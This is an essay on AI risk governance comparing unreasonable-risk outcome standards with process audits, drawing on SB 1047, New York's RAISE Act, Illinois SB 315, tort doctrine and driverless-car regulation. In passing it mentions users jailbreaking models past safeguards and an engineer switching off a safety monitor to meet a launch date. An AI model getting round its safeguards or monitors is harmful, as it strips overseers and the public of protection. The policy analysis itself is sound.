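# Overlapping Safeguards or One Decisive Check in AI Risk Governance

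## Two kinds of check and the question of combining them

Laws meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI models work in two main ways. Some set an outcome standard, which forbids a company from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe but lets the company decide how to stay within that limit. Others require a company to write down how it tests and secures its models, follow those procedures, and let an outsider check that it has done so, which is called a process audit. A legislature can also demand both, as California's did in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The obvious worry about combining them is that companies would pay for two safeguards that provide the same protection.

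Suppose a frontier developer (a company training the most capable general-purpose models) is a week from releasing a new model. Its staff have tested whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power company's network, and they think the safeguards hold. The developer has two legal duties. It may not release the model if doing so creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or enormous economic damage. It must also open its records once a year to an auditor, who checks whether staff followed the company's safety framework, which commits it to particular tests and to particular responses when a test goes badly.

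The company's lawyers argue that the audit is a waste because it changes nothing, whether or not the risk is reasonable. If the risk is reasonable, the public is already as safe as the law requires. If it is unreasonable, the release is illegal however good the paperwork looks.

The argument works only if somebody knows which of the two cases holds, and nobody can determine the risk just by inspecting the model. The company bases its belief that the risk is reasonable on its own testing. If staff skipped half the tests, or a manager overruled the person who objected, that belief may be false without anyone noticing until people get hurt. An auditor might find out sooner. This defense-in-depth reply shows only that an audit could catch a mistaken judgment about risk, which is less than its supporters sometimes want to show. Whether real audits catch enough of these mistakes to justify their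 cost is an empirical question, and the lawyers' argument is still largely persuasive wherever the outcome standard already works well.

### Outcome or process, before harm or after

Whether a rule sets an outcome standard or a process requirement is separate from whether it applies before or after an accident. People often talk as if outcome standards belonged to the courts after an accident and process requirements to regulators before one.

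Research on food and chemical safety offers a useful way to classify what the law tests. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. A regulator can dictate the technology a firm uses or the steps it follows, set a result the firm must reach or avoid, or require the firm to plan. Under a planning rule, the firm finds its own hazards, chooses its own controls, writes procedures and keeps records, sometimes with a third-party auditor certifying compliance. Process audits of AI developers mostly belong with the planning rules, since the auditor holds the developer to procedures that the developer largely wrote.

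Coglianese and Lazer thought planning rules were effective where firms differ a lot and regulators have trouble observing results. American meat inspection was one such case. Inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to map every stage of production, identify the points at which they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point and record whether they kept to it. Processors don't need advance approval for these plans, but they break the rule if their plan is deficient or if they ship contaminated food, however good the plan. A single regulation can therefore combine a process requirement with an outcome standard.

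The two distinctions tend to merge in the economics of accidents. Visscher (2006), in *Monitoring and Supervision in the Economic Analysis of Safety and Security*, separated sanctions for an act from sanctions for harm, and equated the pair with what Donald Wittman in 1977 had called input and output monitoring. A speeding ticket penalizes an input, fast driving, whether or not anyone gets hurt, while damages after a crash penalize the output. Wittman's article was titled "Prior Regulation versus Post Liability", and the pairing is natural for cars because police watch inputs beforehand and courts deal with outputs afterwards. A ban on unreasonable risk does not fit this pairing, because risk is a forecast of an output and a regulator can act on a forecast before anything has happened.

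In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) distinguished three points at which law can intervene. Authorities can prevent an act, as when a restaurant may not open until it passes inspection. They can penalize the act regardless of its consequences, as when they fine a hotel for operating without sprinklers before any fire. Or they can wait for harm, as courts do in accident cases. The first two come before harm, so they count here as ex ante, and the third is ex post. Crossing the two distinctions gives four categories.

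| | Ex ante (before harm) | Ex post (after harm) |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome standard** | A regulator blocks or fines a release because the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. | Victims of a cyberattack sue the developer whose model the attackers used, and a court decides whether the risk was unreasonable. |
| **Process requirement** | An auditor checks each year whether the developer runs the tests that its framework promises. | After an incident, a state fines the developer for having skipped those tests. |

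The top row contains the same legal test applied at two different times, and the timing matters a good deal. In Shavell's example, an act is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society is better off without the act. If the person is liable only after harm occurs, they face a 10 percent chance of losing whatever they own, which deters them only if they own at least 500. A fine of 100 that is sure to be imposed for the act itself deters anyone who owns at least 50. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe would almost certainly be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages, so a ban on unreasonable risk would deter it more if applied at release than in court afterwards.

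But enforcement at release depends on a regulator who can recognize an unreasonable risk. Shavell also argued that the less the state knows about a danger compared with the people creating it, the stronger the case for waiting until harm occurs, because harm is itself evidence of dangerousness. Officials who cannot tell how likely anyone is to step on an exposed wire will struggle to set the right fine for leaving it exposed. AI developers generally know more about their models than officials do. The two considerations conflict, and both are among the four factors listed earlier in Shavell (1984), *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. The other two are the chance that victims never sue and the administrative costs.

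A single proceeding can also combine a process test with an outcome test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a progression in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments (which third-party auditors might carry out), and perhaps eventually need approval before they start. The model is the licensing of rocket launches and risky biological experiments, where regulators want assurance that the risk assessment was thorough, which is a test of process, and that the risks are low, which is a test of outcome. Both tests apply before the activity begins. The paper adds that the burden would be modest because companies already assess risk when planning a run. That partly answers the complaint about cost, though critics could reply that requiring what companies already do may not change much.

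### How precise the law is

Precision is a separate matter that also gets confused with the others. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before people act, while a judge sets the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what they did. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to follow, because people have to guess what they require, and to apply, because a court has to decide what they require. People are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

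In Kaplow's sense, the outcome test "no unreasonable risk" is a standard, and the process test "hire an independent auditor every year" is a rule. But outcome tests can also be exact, and process tests can be vague. A legislature could write an outcome rule forbidding the release of any model that exceeds a stated score on a named test of bioweapons knowledge, though the rule would probably be out of date within months. It could also write a process standard requiring "adequate" testing, which an auditor would find about as hard to interpret as a judge would.

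A developer a week from release can confirm that it has hired an auditor, but it cannot know what a jury will consider reasonable three years later. Process requirements surely appeal to companies partly because they are predictable, which is valuable even if the audit makes the model no safer. Predictability is also why companies would like a passed audit to count in their favor in court.

### The outcome standard already in the background

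In the United States, much of what the top right cell describes exists without any AI statute. Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, has two main tests for liability. Under negligence, defendants are liable for harm they cause by taking less than reasonable care, while under strict liability they are liable for harm they cause regardless of how much care they took.

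Economists define reasonable care with a formula that Visscher traced to a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. An injurer is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is lower than the probability of an accident, p, multiplied by the resulting loss, L, or B < pL. More precisely, the court should compare the cost of each additional precaution with the expected harm it removes. For example, a $3 million safeguard that would cut the chance of a $2 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent removes $10 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. A developer that buys it and still causes the loss owes nothing under negligence but $2 billion under strict liability.

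Under negligence, the court sets the level of care, so it needs evidence about what precautions were available and what the developer did, some of which may come from an audit report. Under strict liability, the developer chooses its own level of care, and the court doesn't need to examine that choice. The developer must also bear the $10 million of expected harm that remains after the safeguard is in place, which gives it a reason to release fewer risky models as well as to release them more carefully. Both tests count as outcome standards here because they let the developer choose its precautions, although a court applying negligence reviews those precautions afterward.

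Writers on AI law generally assume that these doctrines already apply to developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats existing liability law as the background against which developers buy insurance. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers, as professionals, owe their customers a duty of care and likely face a stricter standard than an everyday user. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the standard as that of a "reasonable AI developer", a prudent expert in the field.

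Audits required by a statute such as Illinois's SB 315 can therefore add to an "unreasonable risk" test even if the statute doesn't contain those words. Most process statutes work this way. A developer could pass every audit and still lose a negligence suit, unless the legislature provided otherwise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes proposals to shield developers from liability if they take certain steps, such as submitting to an audit. If the shield were broad enough, the audit would replace the outcome standard rather than add to it.

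It is unclear how solid the background layer is. The victims of a catastrophe would mostly be strangers to the company, and the immediate wrongdoer would often be a user. If that user had jailbroken the model, meaning tricked it past its safeguards, the developer could argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defense only against sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. That seems right as policy, but a developer's lawyer would dispute which jailbreaks count as sophisticated.

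The layers also interact. According to the same paper, industry practice in adversarial testing, risk analysis and outside auditing is already becoming a baseline for other companies. *Operational Agency* points out that plaintiffs in product cases have long used a company's internal safety reports to prove that it could foresee the danger. A process statute makes companies produce more such documents, so a report prepared for an auditor may also become evidence for a plaintiff.

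### Redundancy and the Swiss cheese picture

Safety engineers distinguish between redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means having more than one check that can catch the same failure. Diversity means that the checks differ in method, data, staff or incentives, so they are less likely to miss the same failure. Two auditors who run the same tests on the same records provide redundancy but very little diversity. An auditor and a plaintiff's lawyer provide much more diversity, because the auditor reads the files while there is still time to fix something, while the lawyer investigates after the harm and has a strong financial motive to find what the auditor missed.

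The best-known picture of this idea comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a series of barriers between a hazard and its victims, each with holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes open and close at random. If a hazard passes through one barrier, the next usually stops it, and harm follows only when all the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason divided the holes into active failures, which are the errors and violations of frontline workers, and latent ones, such as bad management decisions or flawed design. At an AI company, switching off a monitor to meet a launch date would be an engineer's active failure, while the budget cut that left nobody to notice would be a latent one.

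The Swiss cheese model fits legal checks only roughly. A process audit can serve as one of the slices, because an auditor who finds a skipped test can get someone to run it before release. A lawsuit protects people only indirectly, when fear of paying damages leads the developer to strengthen its own safeguards before any harm occurs. If the developer is judgment-proof, or expects no one to trace the harm back to it, those safeguards stay weak and the lawsuit adds no protection.

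The reassurance in Reason's model also depends on randomness, because holes that drift at random rarely line up across several slices. But someone trying to misuse an AI model deliberately looks for the holes. And if the auditor, the regulator and the developer all rely on the same flawed test, every slice has a hole in the same place.

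## How an unreasonable-risk standard works and where it fails

A law that forbids releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm requires someone to decide whether the developer should have done more to prevent a disaster. American courts and agencies have made that judgment for decades about barges, steering parts and asbestos. It is easiest when accidents are common enough to count, so it will probably be harder for AI catastrophes.

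### The arithmetic of reasonable care

The Hand formula, B < pL, comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, and the question was whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand put no numbers into the formula. The court held the owner partly responsible because the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic and keeping someone aboard during working hours was a small burden.

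Applying this standard to an AI case would require estimates of a precaution's cost and the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a developer could spend $40 million delaying a release to build and test a filter that blocks help with making pathogens. A catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and the company's staff think the filter would lower the chance of one, over the life of the model, by 1 in 2,000. The filter would then prevent $50 million of expected harm for $40 million, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. But the staff's estimate of the risk reduction could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

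| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Expected harm removed | Developer that skips the $40 million filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $5 million | Took reasonable care |
| 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | Negligent |
| 1 in 200 | $500 million | Negligent |

A court could respond to the uncertainty by averaging the three estimates. If it considered them equally likely, the filter would remove $185 million of expected harm, more than four times its cost. Nearly all of that comes from the highest estimate. If the judge excluded that estimate as speculation and averaged the other two, the figure would drop to $27.5 million and the developer would win. The outcome of a trial over the filter might therefore depend on whether the most pessimistic expert is allowed to testify.

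The formula also gives a strange result when applied to whether to release the model at all. The burden of holding the model back is everything it would have been worth. If that is $2 billion, a release with a 1 in 50 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe breaks even, and one with a 1 in 100 chance passes comfortably. Few legislators who vote to ban unreasonable risk can intend that. They could cap the risk regardless of the benefits, but that would be a different standard from reasonable care in Hand's sense.

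### "Unreasonable risk" in older American law

Congress put the phrase "unreasonable risk" into three major safety laws within about ten years. The first, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, defines vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents and of injury when they happen. In comments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the act, the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) noted that decisions about unreasonable risk mostly arise when the agency pursues a defect or a breach of one of its specific standards. The agency doesn't always need to estimate the probability of harm. In 1977 a federal appeals court held that Cadillac steering parts prone to snapping posed an unreasonable risk because losing the ability to steer was serious enough, even though General Motors could show that there had been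 few injuries.

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 requires more evidence. It lets a federal commission set a safety standard only if the standard is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978), a case about swimming pool slides, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals read this as a balancing test much like Hand's, weighing the severity and likelihood of injury against the cost of the rule. The court struck down a requirement for warning signs because the commission had little evidence that the signs would help.

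The unreasonable-risk standard proved hardest to apply to toxic chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but required the agency to choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA used this power to phase out almost every product containing asbestos. The Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

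The danger of asbestos was well established. The EPA estimated that the ban would save either 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The court wanted separate figures for each product, and for some products the cost per life saved was high. Banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The judges remarked that toothpicks would kill more Americans over the same period than the EPA expected to save by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings. They also faulted the agency for comparing a total ban with no new regulation without considering the options in between.

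The EPA all but stopped trying to ban existing chemicals after that. If ten years of work on a known carcinogen was not enough to prove an unreasonable risk, critics of outcome standards can reasonably ask how a regulator would prove one for an AI model with no past victims to count. But much of the difficulty came from the "least burdensome" clause, which Congress later removed. A 2016 amendment also required the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, which now matter only when the agency chooses a restriction. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last form of asbestos still imported.

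The phrase "unreasonable risk" therefore included a cost-benefit test until 2016 but not afterwards. If an AI law uses the phrase without specifying whether it includes such a test, a court will have to decide.

### The AI bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have forbidden public or commercial release of a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight; and other harms as grave. Harm would not have counted if the model merely supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so testers would have had to assess how much more a novice could do with the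 model than with a search engine.

The developer would have been the first to judge the risk. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Within 30 days of first release, a senior officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General. The statement had to estimate the risk that following the company's own safety protocol would not be enough. This was a sensible requirement because it would have made an executive put in writing how far compliance might fall short of safety.

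The second check was the Attorney General, who had a right to see the unredacted protocol and audit report and to hear about safety incidents within 72 hours. If the Attorney General sued, a court would make the final decision. In deciding whether the developer took reasonable care, the court would consider the quality of the protocol, whether staff followed it, how it compared with those of rival developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive". But the sentence banning release did not mention care, so it is unclear whether a developer that investigated thoroughly and still misjudged the risk would have broken the law.

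The Attorney General could have sought a court order for any violation, and so could in principle have stopped a release before anyone got hurt. Fines for breaching the safety duties, however, required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine for a first violation was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold. That is a fiftieth of the smallest property loss that counted as critical harm. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, which might have been far larger.

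The Legislature also required an independent audit every year from 2026. The auditor had to report on compliance with the whole section of the bill that contained the developer's duties, including the ban on release, so an auditor might have had to give an opinion on the risk itself. But the report mostly had to cover procedure: steps taken, failures to comply and internal controls.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that it would legally require testing that the large companies had already promised to do. Opponents such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng answered that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications, because the maker of a general technology cannot foresee every use. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop most enforcement before harm occurs and instead hold companies liable if their protocols failed to prevent a catastrophe. Later amendments partly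 met this request, and the company then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for other reasons. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models, and that it ignored whether models were being used in high-risk settings. He agreed in his veto message that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

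New York next tried this standard in the RAISE Act. As legislators passed it in June 2025, the act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, argued, much as Wiener had, that the law would hold companies to their own commitments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that its definitions were broad and unclear and that it imposed multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the text with language from California's SB 53. She said she wanted to give the leading technology states a common standard. The amendments also cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million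 and $3 million.

SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, never contained a ban. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener's new bill followed their recommendation of transparency and outside verification. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it preferred disclosure requirements to what it regarded as the earlier bill's prescriptive technical mandates. As Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can sue if it fails to publish the required documents, report an incident or follow its framework. Neither law requires any particular test. Both still define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, but they use the definition to specify what the framework must cover, and they set no limit on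 release.

The change makes the laws easier to enforce, because a lawyer can compare a company's conduct with its published promises without estimating the chance of an epidemic. But a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied, and whether the risk was reasonable would then matter only under ordinary negligence law.

### Automated driving, where regulators want both

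While AI legislators were giving up the ban, vehicle regulators, starting with the European Union, were writing rules around the same words. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a driverless vehicle's risk as unreasonable if the vehicle raises the overall danger to occupants and other road users above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The manufacturer signs a statement that its system is free of such risk and submits the evidence. A government approval authority spot-checks the argument, tests the vehicle on a track and simulates faults.

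The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the processes, training and tools the company uses to find and fix hazards. A manufacturer that passes gets a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can't approve any of the manufacturer's vehicles without that certificate, and the vehicles must still pass their own assessment.

For self-driving cars, "unreasonable" risk can be defined by comparison with human drivers, because governments have counted road deaths for about a century. The AI bills had no such baseline. Someone still has to decide what to compare, since a car could be much safer than human drivers overall but worse around school buses. The Commission required manufacturers to show no increase in risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario.

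In June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved rules that would spread this pairing well beyond Europe. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management systems covering the whole life of the driving system, show that it poses no unreasonable risk, record safety data and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. The January draft centered on a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that any remaining risk is below the unreasonable level, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under that draft, internal and external auditors must examine the management system periodically, and regulators may demand more tests. The draft set no numerical performance thresholds. It required, for example, that the system's driving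 "shall not cause a collision". The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

The rules are not yet in force as an approval requirement. Countries voted on identical texts under two treaties. The text is to become UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 treaty, whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members on July 30 that the regulation would count as adopted after six months (late January 2027) unless more than a fifth of them objected. The United States, Canada and China are outside that treaty, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement that lets each country decide whether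 to put them into its own law. Sidley thought the United States almost certainly wouldn't. NHTSA is instead collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027.

Even when one regulation contains both checks, they may not match. In September 2026, British officials submitted a paper, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, that listed requirements in Regulation 185 with no provision for assessing them and assessment steps with no matching requirement.

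American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after the cars are on the road. No federal rule requires an outside audit of a robotaxi company's safety management system. The recent troubles of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, therefore show how an outcome standard works more or less on its own.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to stay stopped for a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, told the agency that it had recorded 19 such incidents that school year, including one just after a student had crossed in front of the car. Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)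 reports that in December the company announced a recall, said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

Incidents continued, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further cases in Austin from January 2026. In November, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, according to Chen (2026) in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

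Something similar happened on freeways. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. The department said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, and it called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later the company filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two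 Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The outcome standard partly worked here. Regulators acted on the risk without waiting for a crash. Waymo reported no collisions in the original school-bus recall or in connection with the closed freeway lanes. Regulators also didn't need to understand the software to see that a car shouldn't pass a stopped school bus. But the federal regulator learned of the school-bus problem from a news report, and the problem seems to have continued after the repair.

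We can only guess whether an audit would have done better. The EU rules require a manufacturer to have processes for closing safety gaps that appear after its cars are on the road. An auditor applying them could have asked how Waymo tested its school-bus fix before declaring it sufficient. But the auditor could also have certified a well-documented testing process while the cars kept passing buses. The UN rules are not yet in force, so there is no recall record under them to settle the question.

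### Where the standard fails

The most familiar complaint about the standard is that it is vague. The UN draft sets the standard at the safety of a competent and careful human driver, and Consumer Reports objected that this is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it. AI developers don't have even that comparison, because no human job resembles answering millions of strangers' questions about biology and computer security. SB 1047 partly addressed this by comparing developers with one another. That would identify a company much more careless than its rivals, but if every company's protocol were weak, each would look normal. A vague standard also affects how much care companies take.

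Hindsight makes the judgment even harder. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who received parallel evidence but were also told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for skipping the precaution. A jury looking back on an AI catastrophe would probably make the same mistake, which is one reason developers would want a dated record of what they knew and why they went ahead.

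The opposite error gets less attention. When nothing goes wrong, people tend to conclude that the risk was acceptable, but the absence of a rare disaster is very weak evidence of that. If a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of three years without one is 99.85 percent. If the true risk is ten times higher, that chance is still 98.5 percent. A court could therefore learn very little from three such years about whether a release was reasonable or reckless, and a reckless developer would usually look careful.

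That also makes late discovery a more serious problem for AI than for cars. Waymo's cars made their mistakes repeatedly on public streets, often in view of a camera and apparently without hurting anyone, so regulators had time to notice. Reports of minor incidents may reveal similar AI failures, but a model that helps one capable person make a pathogen may give no public warning. If the first sign of danger is an outbreak, the Attorney General's power to stop a release comes too late to prevent it.

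Recall may not be possible either. When Waymo recalled cars in May 2026 because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, every affected vehicle had already received an interim fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo could update every car because it owned them all. A developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, even a court order cannot recover all the copies that others have downloaded.

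The flood report also shows how much the regulator depends on the company. Waymo identified the cars with the fault from its own information about their software and driverless capabilities. That wasn't improper, since nobody else had the information, but the regulator may miss important facts when a company is less forthcoming. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise's initial written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In that case there was at least evidence beyond the written reports, including a victim, many potential witnesses on the street and a video.

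Evidence about a frontier model would mostly be tests that the developer designed, ran and wrote up. Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case for driverless cars risks becoming a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its product is safe enough. A ban on unreasonable risk has the same weakness if the Attorney General has only the developer's account. An auditor could correct some of this before release, but only by checking whether the tests were sound as well as whether staff ran them.

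## What a process audit examines and what it misses

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The audit duty begins in January 2028, so nobody has done an audit under it yet. But the text is detailed enough to show how one would proceed, from the hiring of the auditor to the possible fine.

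### An Illinois audit, step by step

The duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million the year before. The company chooses and pays its own auditor, and no state agency approves the choice. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of engaging people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

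Those rules stop a company from buying a clean report outright, but they do less about the auditor's interest in being rehired. The company hires an auditor every year, and nothing in the act prevents it from replacing one who wrote a harsh report. An auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient, even on a fixed fee.

Once hired, the auditor can see any materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for a document explaining how somebody got past a bioweapons safeguard, but they make it harder for the auditor to recheck details. The act mentions materials but not staff or models. An auditor could argue that it needs to interview the engineer who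 ran a test or query the model, and the company could answer that the records are enough.

The auditor checks compliance with the act's whole section on safety frameworks. The company must publish a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

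In the report, the auditor states whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviation and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough power. This assessment is probably the most useful part, because readers learn more from finding out that the head of safety can't delay a launch than from a list of completed tests. The auditor must disclose its methods, the kind of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.

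Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it generally has to describe what it removed and why. The audit section entitles officials only to a redacted version, even on request. But another section exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports.

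An unfavorable audit report brings no penalty by itself. Only the Attorney General can seek the main penalties, and may sue if the report reveals a violation, such as a failure to follow the framework, or if a company fails to commission an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest company covered has revenue of more than $1 million a day. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the act, but the act does not affect their existing remedies.

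Timing limits what the audit can prevent. The act sets no deadline for the auditor's report, and a developer doesn't have to wait for one before releasing a model. A developer a week from a launch might be ten months from its next audit, and may launch two more models before then. Any deterrent effect has to come from staff knowing that someone will eventually review their records. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Skadden, suggested that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. That could help even if Illinois never fines anyone, since a company that privately discovers it skipped a test can still run it.

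### Compliance, adequacy and safety

A legislature could ask an auditor to check whether a developer follows its own framework, whether the framework is adequate to control the risk, or whether the model is safe. People often call all three "audits". The Illinois audit is almost entirely about compliance.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to asking each new model 200 multiple-choice questions about virology, and to adding safeguards if the model gets more than 90 percent right. A new model gets 80 percent. The auditor confirms that staff asked all 200 questions, scored the answers correctly and sent the result to the right committee, and then reports substantial compliance. The report is accurate, but a multiple-choice test reveals little about whether a model can coach a novice through weeks of failed experiments, and this model may be very good at that. The auditor might suspect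 this and still have no deviation to report, because the developer never promised to test for it.

Even a diligent audit can rank companies in the wrong order if it only compares what each company did with what it promised. Suppose one developer promises 1,000 hours of expert attempts to break its safeguards and completes 900, while a rival promises 100 hours and completes them all. The auditor may have to report a deviation at the first company and none at the second, although the first did nine times as much testing. The first company's lawyers would probably then advise it to promise less the next year.

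The Illinois act lets an auditor go a little further. If a company announces that misuse of its model is very unlikely while its own test results indicate otherwise, the auditor can report a breach of the ban on misleading statements. But the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company that never ran the difficult test may be sincerely optimistic. The framework must also describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before deployment. The auditor can check that the review took place, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the reviewers reached the right conclusion.

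There is still a good argument for an audit confined to compliance. Frameworks are public, so academics, journalists and rival companies can read one and criticize weak thresholds, but they can't see whether the company follows it. An auditor can check this, and without that check the critics may be arguing about a document that staff ignore. This division of labor seems only partly sensible to me, because it depends on frameworks being specific enough to criticize.

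 Many commitments to "appropriate" testing are too vague for a critic or an auditor to use.

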